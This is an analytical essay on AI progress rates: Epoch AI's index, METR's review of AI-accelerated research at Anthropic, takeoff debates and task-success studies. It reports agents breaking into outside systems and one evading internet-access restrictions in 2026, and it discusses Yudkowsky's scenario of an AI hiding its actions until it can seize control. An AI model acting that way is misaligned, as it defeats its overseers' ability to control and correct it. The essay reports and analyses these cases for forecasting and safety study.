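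A single line already accounts for about 94 per cent of the variation in these scores, and adding a break raises this to 96.5 per cent. A high R² is weak evidence for the shape of a trend. METR's exponential fit had an R² of 0.98, yet Ge and colleagues fitted the same time horizons with an S-curve that had already passed its turning point.

The published statistics imply that the break reduces the squared errors by about 42 per cent, which gives an F-statistic of about 10. Epoch AI searched for the break date instead of fixing it in advance, which raises the threshold from 4.6 to around 9, so the result passes only narrowly. This test is rough, partly because Andrews's thresholds assume long series without a trend.

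Epoch AI used two other measures, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which reward a good fit and penalise extra parameters. The Akaike criterion favours the break by about 13.5 to 1 and the Bayesian by about 5.7 to 1. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the 90 per cent interval ran from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

Ho and colleagues tested how often a similar search finds a speed-up in artificial data that contain none. It did so 38 per cent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 per cent depending on the noise and the length of the series. At the average rate, if an analyst is initially 50 per cent confident that there was a speed-up, and the search never misses a real one, a detection should raise that confidence only to 72 per cent. On the real data, Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, with growth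 1.95 times as fast afterwards, just short of the doubling they had required to count it as a detection.

#### Starting at a peak

The size of the speed-up depends heavily on the slope before the break, which depends on the first few models. The table shows growth in Epoch AI's scores from three starting points to GPT-4 Turbo, released on 9 April 2024. From GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the last record in the data, the index rose by 16.6 points a year.

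| First model | Release | ECI | Points a year to April 2024 | Speed-up afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2021 | 104.0 | 9.9 | 1.7-fold |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 4.2 | 4-fold |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 1.4 | 12-fold |

Starting at GPT-4 gives a far larger speed-up than Epoch AI's estimate because GPT-4 was exceptionally good for its time. GPT-4 is 3.2 points above Epoch AI's trend line for models without reasoning training, and GPT-4 Turbo is 2.3 points below it. Comparing the two models therefore hides most of the growth along the line.

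A longer series reduces this problem but adds less reliable scores. Only four of the 17 records came before GPT-4, and their scores are very uncertain. The 90 per cent interval runs from 82 to 110 points for Gopher and from 94 to 127 for Megatron-Turing NLG, another early record holder. Epoch AI reports that leaving out the models from before 2023 doesn't substantially change its conclusions. Judging by the table, leaving them out would, if anything, make the speed-up larger, but the earlier slope would then depend on a few models released after GPT-4.

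#### Whether reasoning models caused the break

Epoch AI links the speed-up to reasoning models and to developers' growing use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. However, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated break and about three weeks after the end of the break's 90 per cent interval.

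The method may explain the mismatch, because two lines that have to meet can represent a change of slope but not a step, and reasoning models seem to have brought both. Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to the record-setting models with and without reasoning. The reasoning line rose by 14 points a year and the other by 6. When o1-preview came out, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher, or about nine months of growth at the slower rate. The two lines cross in early February 2024 if the reasoning line is extended backwards, which is before any of the reasoning models existed. A fit that doesn't allow steps will therefore tend to date the break too early.

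But reasoning may not be the whole explanation, because models without it also began improving faster. In Epoch AI's data, the best of these models gained only 1.4 points in the 13 months after GPT-4, then ten points between April 2024 and the release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025. That is about 11 points a year, not far below the rate for reasoning models. The straight line of 6 points a year does not show this change, and the first model lies above it, the next five below it and the last four above it again. The later rate is somewhat overstated because it is measured from a low point, and some of the gain may be other models catching up with and passing GPT-4. Still, models without reasoning were improving quickly before OpenAI released o1-preview.

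Epoch AI also compared eight trend shapes by fitting each to early data and measuring how well it predicted later scores. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on the ECI, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Several smooth, upward-bending curves did nearly as well on each measure, so the data don't show a sharp break. Epoch AI adds that the label "reasoning" covers several changes that came within a few months of one another, including more computation when models are used and more reinforcement learning. Dating the speed-up more precisely would not separate their effects.

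The growth rate after the break is more certain, because it has held in new data. The original analysis ended in December 2025. From GPT-5.2 Pro that month to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the index rose at a rate of 15 points a year, close to the 15.5 that Epoch AI had estimated. The main uncertainty is how fast the index rose before 2024.

### The training pauses of 2026

Some developers interrupted training in 2026 after their AI agents broke into outside systems. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of OpenAI's reinforcement learning in August, and a hold on the company's largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, after an agent evaded restrictions on internet access. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned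 October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

If progress stops during a pause and then resumes at its old rate, the series steps down from its earlier trend but keeps the same slope. At 14 points a year, a two-week halt leaves the ECI about half a point below trend. That is less than half the typical distance of a record from the trend line, so no break test could detect it. In early September, the lower edge of Epoch AI's forecast range was 3.3 points below the trend, equivalent to a delay of nearly three months. The index also follows the best model from any company, so a rival's release can hide one developer's pause completely.

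The index did go flat in the summer of 2026, but much of the flat stretch came before the August pause. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June, and no model in Epoch AI's data had beaten it by 1 September, when the trend stood at 165.2. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Epoch AI gave it a score of 167, above the trend, which erased an apparent slowdown of almost three months.

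The September pause is not visible in OpenAI's internal use of agents, since the value of the median researcher's daily use rose by 60 per cent from September to October. OpenAI's annualized revenue is the only series with a flat stretch at about the right time. The cancelled October release may have contributed to this, but customers may also have switched to Anthropic for unrelated reasons.

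## Whether progress sped up after October 2025

Public scores show fairly steady AI progress since the speed-up of 2024, which Epoch AI links to reasoning models. But they cover only the models companies release. In November 2026 METR reported on models that Anthropic had not released. It concluded that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, and that most of the speed-up by then probably came from using AI to build AI.

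### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to their summary, quoted by Mowshowitz, the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, gains in algorithmic efficiency, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key Anthropic staff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

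METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic also turned down a few requests for data. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

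Three estimates survive in the public version, and they are easy to confuse:

| Estimate | Speed-up since October 2025 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9-fold | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval) |
| The same, with other assumptions about task difficulty | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement | about twofold | 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The index is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The overall judgement also draws on the redacted evidence and applies only to well-specified tasks. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project shared this judgement.

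Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which describes the model's tests and risks, gives an earlier trend of about 13.6 AECI points a year. If METR's baseline was similar, the new rate is about 26 points a year. At five points per doubling, the time horizon of Anthropic's best models would double every 2.3 months instead of every 4.4.

Concluding from these scores that AI has made AI research much faster requires four premises:

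1. A point on the index represents the same amount of progress in 2026 as in 2024.
2. The index is rising at a faster rate, and did not simply jump once.
3. Faster growth in compute, more staff or catching up with rivals does not explain the change.
4. The use of AI in research does explain it.

### Whether the scale is constant

Converting benchmark scores into capability requires an assumption about how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed. Suppose a company's best models score 50, 80 and 95 per cent on one benchmark in three successive years. The table shows the gain in capability under three different assumptions. Each row has its own units, so only the ratios between gains can be compared across rows.

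| Assumed spread of difficulty | First year's gain | Second year's gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, as in Epoch AI's formula | 1.39 | 1.56 | 1.12 |
| Normal (a bell curve) | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Even between fixed limits | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The same scores therefore imply a slight speed-up, a slight slowdown or a halving of the pace. An index built from many benchmarks is less sensitive, because a model may score near the top of one test's range and in the middle of another's.

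But the problem does affect METR's result. When METR tried other assumptions about difficulty, the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well, as Brinsa reports. The 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the difficulty assumption or from the choice of which models to include. At the low end of the wider range, progress hardly sped up, so the evidence supports the direction of the change much better than its size.

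METR warns that AECI may exaggerate general progress because it concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to verify. However, METR also saw evidence that growth in AECI had sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may tune its models more closely to its own internal benchmarks than to outside ones. A constant amount of tuning would raise every score without changing the growth rate much, so tuning could produce a false acceleration only if Anthropic had done more of it since late 2025.

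### One jump or a steeper slope

Mowshowitz concedes that, judging by released models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, and otherwise kept its old pace. Anthropic placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above its earlier trend, and the later but less capable Opus 4.7 only one point above that trend.

A single jump looks like faster growth at first, but its effect on the average growth rate shrinks over time. Suppose the index had been rising 13.6 points a year and jumped by 5.8 points six months after October 2025. Its average growth rate since October 2025 would be almost 1.9 times the old rate just after the jump, 1.4 times by October 2026 and 1.2 times by October 2027.

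Anthropic's estimates, by contrast, rose as they included newer models. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7-fold. According to Infobae, METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The three figures come from largely the same series, so they aren't independent evidence. Even so, they should have fallen if Anthropic had returned to its old pace after one jump.

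METR considers a lasting change more plausible for this reason. But three of the unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. Models made so close together probably share many improvements, so a second jump that lifted all three could look like a steeper slope. Researchers will need results from 2027 models to tell a second jump from a lasting change.

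### Compute, staff and catching up

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, because compute did not start growing faster. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had suggested that Mythos Preview might belong to a new tier of larger models and that unusually high compute might explain its jump, in which case progress might slow again. Its author had no reliable compute figures for recent models. METR had such figures, but the public can't check its interpretation of them.

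Even with training compute ruled out, other inputs could have contributed to the speed-up, because developers can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they left open how much came from AI. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

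METR had thought a dramatic acceleration unlikely without a large increase in some input, because research has diminishing returns and depends on compute. Whitfill and colleagues' model implies the same, so it would predict Imas and Garicano's result.

This explanation also overlaps with METR's. When Anthropic pays for the computing power to run Claude on its research, that money counts as additional input in an analysis of total spending and as AI assistance in an analysis of who did the work. To settle the question, Anthropic would have to publish its spending on research agents separately from its spending on people and experiments.

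Anthropic may also have looked faster because it started from a low point. Naam accepts that the public record shows an acceleration at the company, but attributes much of it to catching up with the frontier. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If Anthropic had earlier matched the frontier's growth of 15.5 points a year, measured on Epoch AI's index after April 2024, a current rate of 26 points a year would be a 1.7-fold speed-up instead of 1.9-fold. This assumes that a point means the same on both indices, which nobody has shown.

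Catching up probably can't explain all of Anthropic's faster progress. Anthropic gained 26 points a year, about 11 more than the public frontier. Those 11 points equal roughly nine months of progress at the frontier's pace. To have gained all of them by catching up, Anthropic would have had to be nine months behind in October 2025 and no more than level a year later. But Claude Opus 4.5 set METR's time-horizon record in November 2025, so Anthropic was not far behind, at least on software tasks. Some of the 11 points may instead come from comparing Anthropic's internal models with other companies' released ones.

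### How much AI contributed

METR's subjective estimate is that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration as of October 2026. This doesn't mean that AI did 80 per cent of the research. If progress is now s times as fast as before and AI caused a fraction f of the increase, then AI makes progress faster by a factor of

s / (1 + (1 − f) × (s − 1)).

With s = 2 and f = 0.8, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old pace, so AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. If s is instead 1.3 or 3, the ends of METR's range, the factor is 1.2 or 2.1.

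Anthropic's own estimate was near the top of this range. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that it was less sure of this than before because its most concrete tests were saturating (summarised in Benzinga, 2026). The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. According to Brinsa, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but a doubling matters for Anthropic's safety rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible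 that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

#### What staff report

Anthropic's staff give much larger numbers. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, up from about half that for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up instead of two days may still have to wait for computing power.

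Suppose the pace of research is proportional to L^w, where L is effective labour and w measures how much additional labour helps. A twelvefold rise in L doubles the pace only if w is about 0.28. The polls and METR's estimate could therefore both be right if compute for experiments is the main constraint. A simpler explanation is that the staff overestimated.

METR (2026) criticised the sample size, coarse questions and framing of a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and cited earlier research showing that such survey answers tend to be badly calibrated. When Anthropic cited a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interpreted this to mean that AI was as useful as having every employee work at four times the speed, in meetings as well as in coding. It considered a gain of that size very unlikely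 and guessed, with low confidence, that the actual gain was about 1.55-fold.

Controlled experiments would be better evidence, but they have become hard to run. METR's first trial, in early 2025, found that experienced open-source programmers took about 20 per cent longer with AI tools that are now long out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues consider its results unreliable (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). Many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If these are the people whom AI helps most, the trial underestimates the benefit.

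#### What the code shows

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* says that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that the figure still implies a large gain. He finds that if each line is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone make researchers more than twice as productive in every standard economic model he tried.

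A simple model shows how this can follow. Let research output be proportional to

code^a × other work^(1−a),

with the amount of other work held constant. If coding has a weight a of one-third, eight times as much code gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times as much research. But if half of the additional code is worthless, only 4.5 times as much is useful, and the gain falls to 4.5^(1/3), or about 1.65. Coding agents can easily write more code than a task needs, so the assumption about quality is doubtful. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him.

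AI could speed up research without doing it independently, by making ideas quicker to test. According to Brinsa, one researcher recalled in an interview that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments were never run. With AI's help, people now test many more ideas. METR's sources said that most of the benefit still comes from assistance, but Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the speed-up to attribute to AI.

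The timing also complicates METR's explanation. METR thinks that other causes played a large part when growth accelerated in late 2025, and that AI became the main cause during 2026. Progress should then have kept accelerating through 2026, unless the other causes faded just as AI's contribution grew enough to replace them. METR did see signs that some growth rates had risen further, which supports continued acceleration, but the public can't see how strong those signs are.

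METR's conclusion is more credible because it went against expectations. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold for the year. AI assistance is probably now a major cause of Anthropic's progress, but the 80 per cent figure is a guess that outsiders cannot reconstruct.

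### Whether other developers sped up

If AI assistance were enough to double the pace of research, other companies that use it heavily should show a similar change. OpenAI is the best comparison. Its models rose from 150 points on Epoch AI's index with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. The frontier as a whole has risen 14 points a year since September 2024.

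Whether 16 points a year is an acceleration for OpenAI depends on where its earlier trend starts:

| Starting model | Release | ECI | Points a year to GPT-5 | Speed-up afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 10 | 1.6-fold |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.2 | 17 | 0.9-fold |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 15 | 1.1-fold |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 11 | 1.4-fold |

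None of these starting points gives a doubling. METR's baseline for Anthropic begins in March 2024, and the nearest starting point for OpenAI, GPT-4 Turbo, gives no speed-up. The table compares single models, so errors of a point or two in their scores can noticeably shift the shorter trends.

METR's time horizons for released models don't show a doubling in the rate of progress either. Its November update gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 17 points a year at five points per doubling. That is close to OpenAI's rate and well below the 26 points implied for Anthropic.

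This comparison is slightly biased against METR's finding, because the case for a lasting change at Anthropic also depends on unreleased models, and OpenAI may have unreleased models that are equally strong. OpenAI's researchers increased their use of agents elevenfold between May and October 2026, too late to have had much effect on GPT-6 Astra. Any resulting acceleration would show up only in later releases.

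The claim that AI progress has doubled in speed since October 2025 is not yet a stylised fact. It is one developer's estimate, based on about a year of data from its own index, and the estimated speed-up ranges from almost nothing to nearly threefold depending on an assumption that the data can't settle. The weaker claim that Anthropic has sped up is much better supported, both by the public record and by METR's work with access to internal data. METR's work makes this claim more credible than a company's own announcement would, but the evidence still covers only one developer.

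A faster company can eventually change the trend for the whole industry, as has happened with revenue. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Growth sped up largely because Anthropic, the faster-growing company, made up a growing share of the total.

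The capability frontier would do the same if Anthropic kept improving faster than its rivals and released its best models. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 points on Epoch AI's index in June 2026. If Anthropic's models gain 26 points a year on that index, its best model should score about 188 in June 2027, compared with about 177 at the frontier's established rate of 14 points a year. That gap is wide enough for outsiders to tell the two rates apart without Anthropic's internal data.

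## Sudden or gradual change

"Fast takeoff" can mean that AI progress jumps, or only that it is quick. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, notes that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* classifies takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These definitions don't specify whether progress is smooth.

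The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* points out that such a takeoff would still be very quick by ordinary standards. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year, compared with 3 or 4 per cent recently. If each later doubling took half as long as the one before, output would rise continuously but without limit within eight years of the start.

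*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raises the possibility that economic growth can also speed up sharply when AI improves steadily. Suppose AI produces 1 per cent of world output, and its output doubles every year while all other output stays constant. World output would grow by 1 per cent in the first year and 39 per cent in the seventh, although AI's output grew at the same rate throughout.

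### Yudkowsky's jump and Christiano's acceleration

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated in writing whether takeoff will begin with a jump. Yudkowsky expects the world economy to stay on trend until an AI abruptly ends human life. He accepts that weaker systems will come first, but denies that a system with most of a stronger system's technology must have most of its impact.

Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. He says chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the "brain tech" of humans but less than 10 per cent of their impact on the world. Evolution selected our ancestors for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and much the same brains later built nuclear reactors. He infers that a small design change can produce a far more general intelligence, and that AI developers may come across such a change too.

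He adds that the world can respond abruptly to a gradual improvement. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it does has reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts. Self-improvement may also have a threshold, like a nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 generations. If each generation is 1.001 times as large, the reaction grows about 22,000-fold over the same number of generations.

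Christiano replies that developers are trying to make AI useful, whereas evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. He therefore expects usefulness to rise much more smoothly than it did between chimpanzees and humans. He also argues that if an AI could transform itself in a day, an earlier one could have done so in a month and would already have started the takeoff. He thinks large jumps happen mostly in neglected fields, such as computer Go before DeepMind put a large team on AlphaGo, and that few easy gains remain once an industry has invested trillions of dollars.

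In Christiano's account, AI overtakes human researchers when it is improving about as fast as they can improve it. Its impact would then take about a year to double, not a few weeks, and later doublings would come faster. The two men expect different patterns before takeoff:

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| World output | Probably stays on trend | Very likely grows 10 per cent in some year |
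| Investment | May largely miss the approach that leads to takeoff | Reaches trillions of dollars, including in that approach |
| Income from a new AI product | May stagnate or leap | Starts small and grows steadily |
| Ability on a given task | May leap past human level | Often moves slowly through the human range |

Steady progress so far is only weak evidence for Christiano, because Yudkowsky also extrapolates straight lines for the near future. Christiano objected that someone who makes the same near-term predictions as everyone else can't claim credit when they come true. His own forecasts are easier to test. He suggested that OpenAI's coding tool Codex would earn under $10 million a year at first, and that this would double every year. AI revenue has since grown much faster, at several-fold a year, but it did start small and build up. Investment has also risen sharply, as he expected.

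Yudkowsky and Christiano later agreed on a bet about whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of 8 per cent and Yudkowsky more than 16 per cent. AI reached that standard in 2025, so Yudkowsky won. His forecast had made the result at least twice as likely as Christiano's had, which is modest evidence for his judgement. The result shows that AI's mathematical ability improved sooner than Christiano expected, but it does not show that the improvement was sudden.

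### Measuring jumps in years of progress

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, measures a jump by how many years early it arrived:

discontinuity = (new record − old record) / earlier yearly rate − years since the old record.

Suppose the record was 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and is now 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years. For exponential trends, the same calculation uses the logarithms of the values. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is between 10 and 100 years, large if it is at least 100, and robust if the new record clearly departs from the old trend.

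AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology and found that 20 of them had at least one discontinuity, a jump that put progress ten years or more ahead of trend. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put message speeds 2,085 years ahead. Nuclear weapons put the energy released per unit weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead. In all, 63 events caused discontinuities, of which the paper classes ten as large and robust, five as moderate and robust, and 48 as less clear.

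Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a sudden jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image recognition contest won in 2012 by AlexNet, a neural network that helped start the deep learning boom. AlexNet's result is weak evidence because the trend before it covered only two years.

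Large jumps are probably rarer than the survey suggests, because AI Impacts looked for cases that seemed likely to contain them. It found large, robust discontinuities in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent. *A prior for technological discontinuities* estimates that they occurred in about four of 50 technologies, or 8 per cent, and suggests that even this may be too high.

The size of a jump also depends on the assumed trend. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, in which the growth rate itself rises. The same problem could arise in AI, where growth rates have changed within a few years.

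#### Claude Mythos Preview

The best recent candidate for a jump in AI capability is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic fitted a trend to its capability index with a break at Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. The index's annual rise was 15.7 points before the break and 67.4 points after it, or 4.3 times as fast. Two months at the new rate therefore add more to the index than eight months at the old rate, which is the published estimate of Mythos Preview's gain.

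AI Impacts' formula subtracts the two months that passed, which leaves a discontinuity of six to seven months. If the break comes one model earlier, at Claude Opus 4.5, the discontinuity is just under four months. The model's 5.8-point lead over Anthropic's earlier trend amounts to about five months.

These figures are far below ten years, but that threshold is too high for a technology that improves this fast. At 14 points a year, a ten-year jump on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index would be 140 points, more than three times the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. Converting the jump into time horizons is more informative. At five points per doubling, the 5.8-point jump means a horizon a little over twice as long as the trend predicted. This was a noticeable step, but much smaller than the difference between a chimpanzee and a human.

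Marcus doubts that Mythos Preview was much of a step. He cites a graph by Naam in which it is not far off trend on the ECI, a broader measure than METR's software tasks. Naam apparently had a Claude model convert Anthropic's score to the public scale, and an error of a few points could hide most of the jump. METR's measurement can't resolve the disagreement. METR put Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tasks can measure, and normal growth from Opus 4.6's 12 hours would have reached about 17.

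Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research, not AI assistance, but kept the details secret. An undisclosed discovery would fit Yudkowsky's view that one developer can know something important that its rivals do not. But the lead over the trend amounted to only months of progress, which fits Christiano's view that usefulness rises in small steps whose size depends on when companies release their models.

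### Skills that seem to appear suddenly

Individual skills may jump even if broad indices don't. In 2022 Wei and colleagues argued that abilities can appear abruptly as models get larger, and may be hard to predict from the results of smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the way researchers score the tests may create some of these jumps. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) briefly summarises both positions.

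All-or-nothing scoring shows how this can happen. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model must get every step right, and its chance of success on each step is p, regardless of how the other steps went. Its chance of completing the task is p¹⁰. The table shows six successive models that improve steadily on each step:

| Model | Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
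| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 11% |
| 5 | 90% | 35% |
| 6 | 99% | 90% |

On a test of 100 such tasks, the first model would very probably score zero and the second would probably do no better. The last two models would then seem to have acquired the skill suddenly. If researchers gave credit for each correct step, the scores would rise steadily from 50 to 99 per cent, and the jump would disappear. They could also have predicted the jump from the success rate on single steps.

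This explains how a smooth improvement can look sudden, but its effect on users may still be sudden. If a job is worthless unless all ten steps are right, the sixth model is worth far more than the fourth. Yudkowsky's example of an AI that hides its actions is similar, because the operators need to notice only one action to catch it. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger against the claim that jumps are unpredictable than against the claim that they matter. It also doesn't show that scoring explains every reported jump.

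### Crashing waves and rising tides

If most work resembled this ten-step task, AI would automate it in what Mertens and colleagues at MIT FutureTech call "crashing waves", where models fail at nearly all tasks of a certain length and soon afterwards succeed at nearly all of them. With "rising tides", success improves gradually on short and long tasks alike. For a study released in April 2026 and revised in July, the team asked experienced workers to judge AI's answers to thousands of tasks from their own fields.

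Mertens and colleagues took their tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and kept those on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10 per cent of the time. They wrote up to two concrete examples of each task and gave every example to five of 41 models, which produced more than 60,000 answers to about 12,000 examples of 6,648 tasks. Workers with relevant experience rated each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see it, and estimated how long the task would take a person. An answer counted as a success if it scored 7 or more, meaning a manager could use it without edits.

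Overall, 60 per cent of the answers passed. About 50 per cent were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27 per cent were better. Success fell only slowly as tasks got longer. The study and METR both use logistic curves, so one can compare their slopes directly:

| | METR's tasks | Mertens and colleagues' tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Change in log-odds for a task ten times as long | −1.08 | −0.27 |
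| Success on a task ten times as long, if the shorter one has 60% | 34% | 53% |
| Yearly growth in task length at a fixed success rate | 10-fold | 22-fold |
| Time for success to rise from 10% to 90% | 4 years | 12 years |

The last two rows project past growth forward, using METR's November 2026 rate and the study's rate for frontier models from mid-2024 to the third quarter of 2025. Task lengths in Mertens and colleagues' study grow faster than METR's, but success at any given length improves more slowly. In their study, success falls only slightly as tasks get longer, so even a small improvement moves the 60 per cent point to much longer tasks. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Four years is a long time in AI, so by this calculation even METR's tasks don't show a very abrupt wave on average.

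The gains were also broad. Frontier models from 2025 outperformed those from 2023 and 2024 by a similar amount on short and long tasks, and the slopes of success against task length were almost identical for the two groups of models, at −0.28 and −0.27. Newer models improved in most families of occupations. In about half of these families, success didn't fall measurably with task length. Making models larger, by contrast, helped more with short tasks than with long ones.

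#### Why the curve is so flat

Mertens and colleagues considered several reasons why their curve is so much flatter than METR's. METR's suite includes tasks of a few seconds, which O\*NET lacks, but removing the shortest ones changed METR's slope only from −1.08 to −0.99. Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the curve too, but a typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. Mertens and colleagues think the kind of work matters more. METR's tasks often have a single correct outcome, such as finding a subtle bug, while many office tasks have several acceptable answers.

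The study's design may also have contributed. Every example had to contain all the information needed, and models had to answer in at most 700 words. They couldn't open files, use software or ask a client questions. This leaves out many long chains of dependent steps in which one mistake ruins the result. Mertens and colleagues note that the word limit could hurt performance on long tasks, but that would make the curve steeper rather than flatter, and 84 per cent of answers were under 600 words.

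Mistaken ratings are another possible cause. If the true success rates were 90 per cent on short tasks and 30 per cent on long ones, and workers misjudged one answer in five at random, the measured rates would be 74 and 38 per cent. The gap would shrink from 60 points to 36. Mertens and colleagues doubt that noise in judging final answers matters much. Their evidence for broad gains in self-contained writing and analysis is strong, but we can infer much less from it about projects that would take an AI agent several days.

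### Jumps that averages can hide

Average success across many tasks can rise smoothly even when success on each task changes suddenly. If models always failed each of 100 tasks until some date and always completed it afterwards, and those dates were spread evenly over ten years, average success would rise by a steady ten percentage points a year. METR's results for GPT-5 partly fit this pattern, since the model always passed some tasks and always failed others of similar length. Mertens and colleagues' survey can't show whether individual tasks change this suddenly, because only five models attempted each example, apparently once each.

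An average over many skills can hide a sudden jump in one of them. If scores on one of 40 equally weighted tests leap from 0 to 100 per cent, the average rises by only 2.5 points. That rise could be mistaken for ordinary fluctuation, even if the skill is dangerous or very valuable. A smooth index is still evidence against frequent jumps in general ability, because those would raise scores on most of the tests at once.

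Five years without a jump is much weaker evidence against rare jumps than against frequent ones. If the chance of a jump were 50 per cent a year, five years would pass without one only 3 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent of the time if the chance were 10 per cent a year. The models in Mertens and colleagues' survey also predate Mythos Preview, so the survey can't confirm or rule out a change in 2026.

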